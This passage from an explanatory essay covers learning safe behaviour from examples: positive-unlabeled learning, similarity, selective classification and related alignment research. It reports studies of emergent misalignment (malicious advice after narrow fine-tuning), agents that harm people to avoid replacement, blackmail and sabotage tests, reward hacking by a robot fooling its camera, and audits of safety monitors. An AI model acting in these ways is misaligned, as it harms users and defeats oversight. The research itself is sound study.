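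The designers could also assume that the demonstrator picks at random from all the correct answers. Maximum likelihood then favors rules that accept fewer answers, as the size principle does, but this can also fail. Suppose the true rule accepts 101 answers to a question and a false rule accepts 100. The two rules share one answer, and the demonstrator gives it every time. Its probability is 1/100 under the false rule and 1/101 under the true one, so each demonstration favors the false rule. A learner that adopts the false rule and picks at random from the answers it accepts will be right 1% of the time. A learner that uses the weighted vote gives the shared answer, because both rules accept it.

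These worst cases don't show that training on demonstrations usually fails. If the designers can narrow the demonstrator's behavior to a short list of possibilities, maximum likelihood works well. Real networks also have tendencies that may favor A over B on new questions. But the designers would be relying on those tendencies, because the demonstrations don't determine the choice.

### Bad examples and missing candidates

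So far every example has been truly acceptable. In practice, someone may label a contaminated burrito as safe. Kleinberg and colleagues handle this by reducing the weight of a candidate that conflicts with an example instead of dropping it. If $B$ of the examples are bad, one version of the method makes at most

$$2\,(B + \log_2 N)$$

mistakes. With a million candidates and ten bad examples, this is at most 59. If bad examples keep coming, the number of mistakes may have no limit. Kleinberg and colleagues can then promise only that the learner's error rate will be no worse than the adversary's. A system that learns from people who are careless 1% of the time may therefore go on being careless about 1% of the time.

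The guarantees also require the true set to be on the list. Suppose the learner in the integer game believes the true set is "from −i upward" for some $i$, when it is really "all even numbers". After seeing 0, 2, 4 and 6, it might produce 7 as the next number up. Every output it chooses this way will be wrong, and no example will reveal the mistake, because every even number fits the set of all integers. A burrito maker that has never considered the rule "contains no toxins" has the same problem.

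The theorem allows the designers to make the list so long that the true set is almost certainly on it, but the number of examples needed then becomes a problem. *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning* shows that this number is infeasible even for regular languages, which are among the simplest kinds computer scientists study. Anastasopoulos and colleagues note that for some simple classes it may exceed any bound a computer could calculate. The theorem therefore shows that a learner doesn't need to name the criterion, but not that it could become reliable in a reasonable time.

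### Adding examples of harm

Also showing the learner what is harmful does not always solve these problems. Anastasopoulos and colleagues study a game in which the adversary lists a target set $K$ and a harmful set $H$, which may overlap. The learner has to produce members of $K$ that aren't in $H$. If there are none or only finitely many, it has to output a special symbol that means "nothing safe to say". They prove that this is at least as hard as naming the true set in Gold's game, so no learner can do it for every pair of lists.

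To illustrate the difficulty, suppose $K$ is all integers, and $H$ is either all integers or all integers from $-i$ upward for some $i$. The adversary begins by listing 0, 1, 2 and so on as harmful. The learner must eventually produce a negative number, because the negative numbers may all be safe. If it produces −5, the adversary lists everything from −5 upward as harmful and waits for the learner to go lower. If this continues forever, every integer turns out to be harmful and the learner should have stopped, but at each stage it had a good reason to go on, since lower numbers might still have been safe.

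In Gold's game, negative examples were enough because the adversary eventually labeled everything outside the true set. Here the adversary lists only the harmful items, and an item it has shown as a member of $K$ may later turn out to be harmful too. Similarly, a common reply in the human conversations used to train a system may turn out to be dangerous for some users.

The problem becomes solvable if every possible combination of the target set $K$ and the harmful set $H$ leaves infinitely many safe outputs. The learner then assumes the smallest plausible $K$ and the largest plausible $H$, and produces an output that is in that $K$ but not in that $H$. The problem is also solvable if only finitely many members of $K$ are harmful. Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that narrow definitions of safety are achievable in principle, but that a very broad definition of harm can make the task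 impossible.

Labeled examples of invalid outputs also matter for checking a system after training. *Flood and Harvest* (2026), a study of how AI could generate valuable mathematics, reports in its survey of related work that a checker given only valid examples can't in general detect whether a system produces invalid outputs, but one also given labeled invalid examples can. Designers might therefore train a system on positive examples alone and still need negative ones to find out whether the training worked.

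## Adding unlabeled cases: positive-unlabeled learning

Designers who have only a few positive examples often have many more cases that nobody has judged. For example, reviewers might have marked 1,200 of an office AI's 10,000 logged actions as acceptable. The other 8,800 include both acceptable and unacceptable actions. Learning from such data is called positive-unlabeled (PU) learning. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list diagnosed diseases. Many people with diabetes are undiagnosed, so a patient whose record doesn't list it may still have it.

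Unlabeled cases can provide evidence that a rule is too broad, which positive examples alone cannot do. Suppose reviewers mark a random 20% of acceptable actions, and the log contains 20 actions that send customer data outside the company, none of them marked. If such actions were always acceptable, the chance that all 20 would be unmarked is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%. The learner therefore has good evidence that at least some of them are unacceptable, even though nobody has labeled any of them unacceptable.

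### Correcting for missing labels

The simplest way to use the log is to train an ordinary classifier to predict whether an action has a label. Its outputs will be too low, because most acceptable actions have none. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how to correct them if every positive case has the same chance $c$ of getting a label. A case $x$ gets a label only if it is positive and someone labels it, so $P(\text{labeled} \mid x) = c \times P(\text{positive} \mid x)$, and therefore

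$$P(\text{positive} \mid x) = \frac{P(\text{labeled} \mid x)}{c}.$$

If the classifier gives an action a 0.15 chance of having a label and $c$ is 0.2, the action has a 75% chance of being acceptable. If the designers wrongly set $c$ to 0.15, the result is 100%, and if they set it to 0.3, the result is 50%. An error in $c$ multiplies every probability by the same factor, so it keeps the actions in the same order but changes which ones pass a fixed threshold. If $c$ is set too low, actions that should fail will pass.

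Elkan and Noto estimate $c$ by averaging the classifier's outputs over labeled cases. In an artificial test with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, they labeled 20% of the positives and estimated $c$ as 0.193. The method assumes that anything that looks like a labeled case is certain to be positive. If such cases are positive only 80% of the time on average, the estimate will be about 0.16 when the true value is 0.2, and the action with a 75% chance of being acceptable will appear to have a 94% chance. Apart from random noise, this error always makes actions look safer than they are.

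### Counting mistakes without bad examples

Designers also want to know how often a rule will accept something unacceptable. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, build on an estimate that du Plessis, one of the co-authors, had developed in earlier work. If $\pi$ is the share of all cases that are positive, the estimated error is

$$\hat{R} = \pi R_P^{+} + R_U^{-} - \pi R_P^{-}.$$

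When every mistake has a loss of 1, $R_P^{+}$ is the share of labeled cases that the rule rejects, so the first term estimates the false negatives. $R_U^{-}$ is the share of unlabeled cases that the rule accepts, so this term counts every accepted unlabeled case as a mistake. Many of those cases are positive, so the last term uses $R_P^{-}$, the share of labeled cases that the rule accepts, to subtract them.

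Suppose 60% of the office AI's actions are acceptable, and a rule accepts 90% of the labeled actions and 62% of the whole log. The false negatives are $0.6 \times 0.1 = 6\%$ of all actions, and the false positives are $0.62 - 0.6 \times 0.9 = 8\%$. The total error is 14%. The designers have estimated the false positives without identifying any unacceptable actions. But if they believed 68% of actions were acceptable, they would estimate the false positives at only 0.8%.

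The formula needs a random sample of all the AI's actions, so the designers have to use the whole log and ignore the labels. If they used only the 8,800 unlabeled actions, the share of acceptable ones would be 55%, because reviewers had already removed 1,200 acceptable ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* that overlooking this difference made some methods perform much worse. They also found that researchers had often tuned their methods with labeled negative cases, which PU learning is not supposed to need.

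A large neural network can exploit the estimate by memorizing the labels. If it accepts the 1,200 labeled actions and rejects everything else, it has no false negatives, and its estimated false positives are $0.12 - 0.6 = -48\%$. A negative number of mistakes is impossible, but training would reward it. Kiryo and colleagues therefore replace the last two terms with

$$\max\{0,\; R_U^{-} - \pi R_P^{-}\},$$

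so the network gains nothing by pushing the estimate below zero. In practice, when the estimate falls below zero on a batch of data, their algorithm adjusts the network to raise it again. They tested this on telling even from odd handwritten digits, with 100 labeled positives and 59,900 unlabeled images. With the original estimate, the error on new images fell and then rose again. With the correction it stayed low, and ended below that of a network trained on 100 positives and 50 labeled negatives.

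### The unknown share of acceptable cases

These methods need to know either $c$ or $\pi$, but the log gives only their product. In the log, 12% of actions have labels, so $c \times \pi = 0.12$. It could be that 60% of actions are acceptable and reviewers labeled 20% of those, or that 40% are acceptable and reviewers labeled 30% of those. Training can't determine $\pi$ either. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) points out that a learner allowed to choose $\pi$ can bring the estimated error to zero by setting $\pi$ to 1 and accepting every action.

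The log does set a lower limit on $c$. If reviewers labeled 20% of calendar lookups, a $c$ of 0.15 would give lookups a 133% chance of being acceptable, so $c$ must be at least 0.2. It could still be anything higher. To choose a value, researchers add an assumption, such as that every case in some recognizable group is positive. If calendar lookups are always acceptable, $c$ is exactly 0.2. Bekker and Davis list three other assumptions, the weakest of which is that the distribution of negative cases is not a mixture that contains the distribution of positive ones.

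Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) observe in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that all these assumptions attribute as many missing labels as possible to infrequent labeling. This is the least cautious reading of the log, because it makes the estimated share of acceptable actions as large as the data allow. If calendar lookups were acceptable only two-thirds of the time, the true $c$ would be 0.3, and the action that seemed 75% likely to be acceptable would be only 50% likely to be.

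### When reviewers label only the clearest cases

Even knowing the right value of $c$ helps little if some acceptable actions are much more likely to be labeled than others. Bekker and colleagues note that people often label the cases that are easiest to obtain or "more obviously positive". Anyone who asks for clear examples of acceptable behavior is asking labelers to select the obvious cases.

Suppose $c$ is 0.2 on average, but reviewers rarely approve late refunds because they must first read a long correspondence. Payments to a familiar supplier have tidy paperwork, so reviewers approve genuine ones more often. Some of these payments go to a new bank account, and half of those are fraudulent. The share of cases that get a label equals the chance that a case is acceptable times the chance that an acceptable case gets a label. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*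 (2026) also uses this relation.

| Action | True chance of being acceptable | Chance of a label if acceptable | Share with a label | Estimated chance of being acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late refund | 0.9 | 5% | 0.045 | 0.225 |
| Payment to a supplier's new account | 0.5 | 40% | 0.20 | 1.0 |

The AI would refuse the refunds and make the payments with complete confidence. Every label is correct, since the reviewers never approved a fraudulent payment. More labels from the same reviewers wouldn't help, because the shares would stay the same.

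Selective labeling doesn't always mix up the ranking of actions like this. Bekker and Davis describe a setting where an example's chance of being labeled depends only on how likely it is to be positive, and rises with that likelihood. The estimated probabilities are then wrong, but the safest actions still rank highest. The ranking can be wrong when reviewers respond to something else, such as tidy paperwork, which a fraudster can also produce.

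If designers know each action's chance of getting a label, they can correct for the missing labels. A labeled refund with a 5% chance stands for 20 acceptable refunds, 19 of them unlabeled. Bekker and colleagues count it as 20 positive cases and subtract 19 negative ones, to cancel the unlabeled refunds that the learner wrongly counted as negative. They prove that the resulting estimate of the error is unbiased. If designers have to guess these chances and guess too low, acceptable cases will seem more common than they are.

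Learning these chances from the log runs into the same problem as learning $c$. A type of action may have few labels because it is usually unacceptable or because reviewers seldom look at it. Bekker and colleagues assume that labeling depends on fewer features than acceptability does. If labeling depended only on the department, for example, the designers could estimate a separate $c$ for each department. Their practical method alternates between estimating which unlabeled cases are positive and estimating how likely positive cases are to get a label. It improved their classifiers, but it can't separate acceptability from labeling if the same paperwork affects both in ways the designers don't know. *PUe* (2026), which also reweights cases by their estimated chance of a label, shows that such estimates can't be completely unbiased.

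A more reliable solution is to pick actions at random and have reviewers judge every one, however long it takes. But this would also produce labeled examples of unacceptable actions, so the designers would need PU learning much less.

### Dangers missing from the log

Unlabeled data can provide evidence against a dangerous kind of action only if they include examples of it, as the log did with the 20 unlabeled transfers of customer data. If the AI has never had the chance to disable a backup system, the log fits rules that allow this just as well as rules that forbid it. The estimate of false positives doesn't help, because it covers only the mix of actions in the log. A log of 10,000 actions has only about a 1% chance of including something that happens once in a million actions.

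Two recent papers on finding the step at which an AI agent went wrong illustrate the difference. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) trains a model on agents' internal activity during successful runs and uses it to find steps in failed runs that depart from the usual pattern. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) instead trains on failed runs in which nobody has marked the faulty step. It reports better results than a method trained only on successes, and argues that successful runs "carry no decisive-error signal". An unusual step may be harmless, and a model trained only on successes cannot learn which unusual steps cause failure.

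### Training robots with unlabeled experience

*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) applies PU learning to simulated robots. One common method trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's behavior from the robot's and rewards the robot for behavior classified as the expert's. This treats everything the robot does as a failure. As the robot improves, the classifier can only distinguish the two by irrelevant details such as the lighting, and it stops rewarding success. Xu and Denil treated the robot's behavior as unlabeled, since it includes both successes and failures. When lifting an object, their robot learned faster than with the usual method and came close to the expert's performance.

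They also used PU learning to detect when a robot's learned reward was unreliable. The positive cases were situations covered by the reward model's training data, and the unlabeled cases were whatever the robot encountered. The robot got no reward in situations that a classifier marked as unreliable for the reward model. Before this check was added, one robot learned to drop the object while its gripper was outside the camera's view, and its reward stayed high. With the check, the reward fell to zero as soon as the gripper left the view.

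This partly solves the problem of missing dangers, because the robot's own exploits become part of the unlabeled data. But the robot has to try them first, which is fine in a simulation but may not be elsewhere. The method also needs a value for the share of successes in the unlabeled data. Xu and Denil searched for a value that worked and chose 0.5, although the true share rises as the robot improves. With lower values, the classifier labeled nearly everything a failure, and with higher values, nearly everything a success. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) also used 0.5 throughout.

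### Language models and agents

Chatbot users sometimes copy an answer they like, but they seldom mark the ones they dislike. They also copy factual answers much more often than conversational ones, so the labeling is selective. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model on such data by estimating both how likely a user is to like an answer and how likely the user is to act on that preference. On a dataset about the safety of answers, their model accounted for 79% of the variation in the dataset's own ratings, compared with 65% for Kiryo and colleagues' method and 55% for treating every unlabeled answer as bad.

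Wang and colleagues then used the reward models to train a language model. Its safety score on HarmBench, which tests how models respond to harmful requests, was 0.93 with their method and 0.84 with the simplest method. This is a large improvement, but they simulated the users' behavior from datasets that already had a rating for every answer. Real users may also copy an answer because it is harmful, and the method would count that as approval.

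*Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) uses a larger model's answer as the positive example and treats a small model's answers as unlabeled. The small model ranks its answers by comparing them with the larger model's, then learns to favor the ones it ranked highly. No person has to judge the answers, so the result depends on the quality of the larger model's answer and how well the small model compares answers.

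*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration of selective labeling in AI safety. It studies automatic monitors that raise an alarm when an AI agent seems to do something unsafe. Between 39% and 58% of the alarms were false, and the researchers wanted to rank the alarms so that people could review the likely false ones first. As positive examples, they used 40 safe runs that had raised no alarm in each of four test settings. This selection produced only clear cases, while the safe runs they wanted to find had all set off alarms.

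Of the 27 alarms that Kiryo and colleagues' method ranked as most likely to be false, about 13 were false, no better than chance. Yan and colleagues adjusted the safe examples to look more like runs that set off alarms, and trained the model less strongly to treat plausible false alarms as unsafe. About 23 of their top 27 were false. On a larger test with 4,054 alarms, however, only 94 of the roughly 200 alarms in the top 5% were false, so more than half were genuine. Yan and colleagues use the ranking only to decide which alarms people review first, and leave every alarm in force until someone has checked it.

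## What a set of examples leaves undecided

A system that learns from acceptable cases has to judge which new cases are like them, whether its examples come from a clean list or a half-labeled log. One objection is that this judgment relies on a hidden criterion. Any two things are alike in countless respects, so the learner has to treat some as more important than others.

### Alike in what respect

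The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that two things are similar only in a certain respect, which can be surprisingly hard to state. People easily recognize the letter B in different handwriting. Some writers had proposed that all inscriptions of a letter are topologically equivalent, meaning that one can be stretched into another without cutting or joining anything. Goodman pointed out that two inscriptions of the same letter can fail this test, while inscriptions of different letters can pass it. For example, a B with one loop not quite closed is equivalent to an O.

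In 1969 Satosi Watanabe had proved a more extreme result, the ugly duckling theorem. If every possible way of grouping a finite set of objects counts as a property, any two different objects have equally many properties in common. A duckling is then as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. Three burritos show this: one with beans, one with beef, and one with beans and botulinum toxin. They can form eight groups, counting the empty one, and any two of the burritos appear together in exactly two of those groups.

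| Group | A property that picks it out |
|---|---|
| None of them | Contains gravel |
| Bean | Contains beans and no toxin |
| Beef | Contains beef |
| Poisoned bean | Contains toxin |
| Bean, beef | Contains no toxin |
| Bean, poisoned bean | Contains beans |
| Beef, poisoned bean | Contains beef or toxin |
| All three | Is a burrito |

Each pair shares exactly two properties. The two safe burritos are both burritos and both toxin-free, and the two bean burritos are both burritos and both contain beans. With $n$ objects, each pair would share $2^{n-2}$ properties.

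A learner that ignores the property "contains beef or toxin" because it sounds contrived is already giving some properties more weight than others. It has to, because if it treated all groupings equally, five good burritos would give it no reason to think that a sixth burrito resembles them more than a brick does.

### Whether the weights have to be ideal

Researchers who think that a safe AI must know nearly everything people value can argue that the right weights already depend on those values. A toxin should get more weight than beans because people care more about staying alive than about fillings. New situations also bring new respects in which cases can differ. Until someone can copy a human mind into a computer, nobody has to decide how much it matters that the copy forgets everything after a year. On this view, even judging whether a new case is close enough to the examples requires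 value extrapolation.

The other side can answer that the weights only have to be high enough. Suppose a learner takes the difference between a new burrito and the nearest good one in each feature, multiplies it by that feature's weight, and adds up the results. It rejects any burrito with a total above 10. If the good burritos contain no toxin and 2 units are lethal, any toxin weight above 5 excludes every lethal burrito, however well it matches in other respects. In general, with a rejection threshold $t$ and a smallest dangerous difference $\delta$, the weight must satisfy

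$$w > \frac{t}{\delta}.$$

A weight of 6 on toxin is enough, and 600 is also safe, though the learner would then reject burritos with harmless traces of toxin. An ideal criterion would need the exact trade-off between toxin, taste and price. Irrelevant features, such as the color of the plate, only cause more false negatives. Features can also cover dangers that nobody listed. For example, a learner that compares where the ingredients came from might reject anything from a chemical supplier, even without information about what the chemical does.

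In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky thought it was clearly false that predicting a top Go player's moves is easier than making equally good ones. A predictor has to match the player's choice in every position, while an equally strong player only needs to find a good move. Likewise, a burrito maker needs only some safe recipes.

The argument for good-enough features is convincing where people know what kinds of things can go wrong. It still requires every serious danger to change at least one feature by enough to matter. Designers can check this for a kitchen, but checking it is much harder for a technology nobody has used.

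### Burritos and pictures of burritos

Camera images are a poor choice of feature, because a poisoned burrito and a safe one can look identical. A rule that depends only on images must then classify both the same way, however conservative the rule is. Yudkowsky therefore wanted to draw the boundary around the causes of the images. The AI would use its model of the world to infer what the five good burritos contained and how the cook made them, then compare a new burrito with that. It could also account for an ingredient it had added itself, even if the camera didn't show it.

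Every image has many causes. A cook combined ingredients, the result reflected light, and the light reached a camera. A learner can't tell from the labels which of these the designers meant, so it might accept a good photograph of a burrito placed in front of the lens. A conservative learner can partly avoid the choice by requiring a new case to match the examples at every stage. It would reject the photograph because no cook made it from food, and a poisoned burrito because of its ingredients.

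This works only if the AI's model of the world includes the relevant causes. A model that represents objects only by shape and color leaves out poison. The robot that fooled its own cameras with a block had a similar problem until it got data on its joints.

### Examples chosen to teach

A teacher can remove some of the ambiguity by choosing good examples. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of teaching the concept of even numbers. Random draws are as likely to produce 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202, but a learner who sees only 2s will probably conclude that the concept is "the number 2". If the only alternatives are that concept and "even numbers up to 202", three 2s favor "the number 2" by about a million to one, while 2, 18, 202 rules it out.

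In their model, a helpful teacher with concept $h$ in mind chooses examples $d$ with a probability proportional to

$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}.$$

The teacher favors examples that would make the learner believe in $h$, and does so more consistently when $\alpha$ is larger.

Their experiments tested whether people teach this way. In the first, 59 people moved across a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The others earned one if a partner who saw their path could work out which goal was right. For two of the goals, approaching from one direction made the goal clearer. People who were showing a partner the goal chose that direction 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were only trying to reach it.

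In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with white tiles, which were always safe, and tiles in three colors. Each color was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, and participants knew which. People doing the task took an efficient route, which might reveal nothing about the colors. People showing it walked over safe colors when they could have used white tiles, and went back and forth between them. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people doing the task. A standard algorithm that infers rewards from behavior also learned the true values better from showing than from doing.

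Good examples can therefore convey what to avoid. If someone walks over every color except cyan, cyan is probably dangerous. Reviewers who label only the most obvious cases lose this advantage. But the participants had only eight combinations of safe and dangerous colors to distinguish, and they knew all eight. People can't choose examples to rule out a danger they don't know about, as when a cook choosing example burritos has never heard of botulinum.

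### One narrow fault

Language models learn much of what they treat as similar from human writing, and designers can't simply inspect what they have learned. These learned similarities can extend a narrow lesson well beyond its subject, as Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests and answers, where the answers contained security flaws that the users hadn't asked for. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious answers, such as advice that would electrocute the user, to questions unrelated to programming. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

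Schreiber and Goldstein note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the often-quoted rate of about 20% bad answers comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

The controls in the original experiment matter as much as the rate. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code or in models trained on insecure code framed as educational. The models in the educational version still learned to write insecure code, but the stated purpose changed what else they learned.

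Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) extended the experiment to eight kinds of advice, from health to car maintenance. For each, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on wrong advice of any kind made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct advice did not. Asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

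Later work found the effect to be real but uneven. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It appeared late in training, and stopping just before it appeared preserved an average of 93% of what the model would have learned about writing insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes the effect as brittle, because superficial features of the training data strongly influenced it. Differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to reverse the damage almost at once.

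*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models and 13 training datasets, counting only bad behavior outside the subject of the training. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no such behavior. Two models with the same overall rate of misalignment could have quite different faults, so designers can't tell from a single score what a model has learned.

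### What carries a lesson across subjects

Wang and colleagues explain the effect by personas. A model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Becoming more like a malicious character makes bad car advice more probable, so training on such advice strengthens that character, including the character's other behavior. They found an internal feature associated with speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it produced misalignment, and weakening it suppressed misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features in four open models to web texts about villains, domination and harmful agency.

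Other researchers also look for an explanation in what the model already represents as similar. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares internal representations to examine whether this kind of generalization is unexpected given the original model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues predicted a model's alignment scores on particular questions from its internal activity before fine-tuning. The cause remains contested, as Domingues and colleagues point out. Some researchers emphasize the training process or the intent that the examples imply.

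Whichever explanation is right, these models did not learn a conservative concept. The narrow rule "write insecure code" fitted all the examples, but some models learned something much broader. Designers who use good examples can't assume that a model will learn only what the examples have in common, or that it will stop when a situation falls outside its experience.

Errors in the examples are another concern. With 6,000 health questions, Wang and colleagues saw misalignment when a quarter of the answers were subtly wrong. With code, three-quarters of the examples had to be wrong. But the malicious feature was already noticeably more active when only 5% were wrong and the model still passed every test for misalignment.

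### Good traits can spread too

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, tested the reverse effect at OpenAI. They mixed a small number of realistic conversations into a model's ordinary reinforcement learning to reward traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 other tests than a model that had the same amount of training without these conversations. When all the added conversations were about health, the model still improved on tests of deception and reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating).

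This is encouraging for teaching good behavior by example. But reinforcement learning requires a score for each answer, so the designers had to describe honesty and the other traits well enough to grade them. The experiment shows that a partial criterion applied in one area can improve behavior elsewhere. It provides less evidence about what a model would learn from unscored examples.

The model was also harder to corrupt with bad medical examples. But the comparison model in that test had not been trained with reinforcement learning, so the benefit may not come from the good traits.

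### One principle or many

Designers can also tell a model what they want in words. In constitutional AI, one model compares pairs of answers using written principles, and its choices become training data for another. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), a study from Anthropic, compares principles written against five specific traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation, with the single instruction to do "what's best for humanity".

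The general principle discouraged the five traits almost as well as the specific principles did. Paid raters judged a chatbot trained with it to be nearly as harmless as one trained on principles that directly targeted harmful answers. Specific principles gave finer control over particular harms. The models were from 2023, and the tests mostly measured their stated desires.

The model had to supply nearly all of the content of the five-word principle, so this result does not show that five words can serve as a criterion. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses the resulting risk that a model takes its idea of what is good for humanity from its training data and favors the perspectives common there. A general principle, like a set of examples, leaves open which features of a case matter.

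Constitutional AI uses principles to select the training examples, but the final model never has to read the principles. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argued that this forces models to "reverse engineer the ideal behavior from examples". OpenAI instead gave a model the relevant safety rules and had it reason about them as it answered requests. It then removed the rules from the prompts and trained on the reasoning and answers, so that the model would learn to recall the rules itself. The resulting model, o1, refused more harmful requests than GPT-4o and fewer harmless ones, and OpenAI reports that the improvement carried over to unfamiliar kinds of cases. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, since o1 also reasoned at length before answering and GPT-4o did not.

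### The same examples with different reasons

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, isolated the effect of stated reasons more cleanly. They first trained one copy of a small language model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by valuing affordability. They trained a second copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a fondness for America. They then trained both copies on the same statements of those preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The cheese examples fitted both values, and the documents determined which one each copy learned.

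In a further experiment, larger models acted as email agents that discover they are about to be replaced and can prevent it by doing harm. The training examples were only simple conversations. When the models were first trained on documents explaining how they should regard their own replacement, and then on the examples, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Training without the documents, on examples that included reasoning about the same guidance, left the rates at 48% and 14%. Neither the documents alone nor the examples alone came close to the combined result. With up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, though, the second model did about as well without the documents.

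Li and colleagues also compared a document containing five bare rules with two longer versions, one that explained the reasons for the rules and one that divided them into many subrules. Both longer versions improved behavior. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harm. One model did this in 20% of cases, which fell to 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference at Anthropic. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar opportunities reduced the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The instructions that produced these explanations may have improved the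 answers in other ways, so the reasons might not account for the whole reduction.

A much smaller set of examples worked equally well, although it was less like the tests. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. The most important step in making them was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes the character and values Claude should have. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

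Stated principles and reasons therefore did improve behavior in new situations, sometimes by a large amount. They were far from an ideal criterion, since none of these documents ranks every possible action and the models had to interpret them. Models also don't always follow principles they can state. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes this as a common failure and trains models to answer more consistently with their own stated rules. The training worked without making the models refuse more harmless requests.

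Examples without enough explanation can also make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that resembled the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from that training, the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

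## Acting only when confident: selective classification

Even carefully chosen examples will leave some cases undecided, so a system that learns from them has to recognize those cases. Researchers study this problem as selective classification and judge a system by its coverage, the share of cases it accepts, and its selective risk, the error rate on those accepted cases.

The system that gave verdicts on 60 of 100 burritos got 3 wrong, for a selective risk of 5%. If it had judged only the 20 it was surest about, it might have made no mistakes, and if it had judged all 100, it might have made 18. The risk-coverage curve plots the risk at every such cutoff. Abstaining lowers the risk only if the system is wrong less often when it is surer. If its confidence had nothing to do with its accuracy, its risk would be about 18% at any coverage.

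*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes three ways to choose a point on this curve. Designers can set a penalty for mistakes, cap the risk and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv capped the risk of deep neural networks by using a labeled sample to choose a cutoff that keeps the risk below the cap with high probability.

### How sure is sure enough

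C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for abstaining in papers from 1957 and 1970. Suppose a right action gains 1, a wrong one loses $L$, and abstaining gains and loses nothing. If an action has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected value is $p - (1-p)L$. The system should act only if this is above zero, which means

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

If a mistake does 99 times as much harm as a success does good, the system should act only when it is more than 99% sure. If the ratio is 999,999 to 1, that threshold rises to 99.9999%.

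The rule assumes that the system has the correct value of $p$, and at high stakes a small error in $p$ can cause large losses. Suppose $L$ is 999,999 and the system estimates $p$ at 99.99995%, but actions like this one are right only 99.9% of the time. The system will act, and each such action will lose about 999 on average.

Testing can reveal this kind of overconfidence, but it takes a very large number of trials, as it did for a quantilizer's base distribution. If a system makes a mistake in one action out of a million, the chance that $n$ independent actions include no mistake is $(1 - 0.000001)^n$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower than that, the designers need this chance to be at most 5%, so

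$$n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{0.000001} \approx 3{,}000{,}000.$$

About 300 trials without a mistake are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that an error rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. Only the cases that the system accepts count, so a system that accepts 60% of cases would have to go through five million to produce three million actions. A reviewer who checked one action a minute would need about 25 years of full-time work to check them all. If one action turned out to be a mistake, the test would need about 4.7 million actions in total.

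Even a perfect record over three million actions is weak evidence about how the system handles rare kinds of cases. If one accepted action in a million is of a kind that the system gets wrong half the time, the overall error rate is still below one in a million.

### Acting only where every hypothesis agrees

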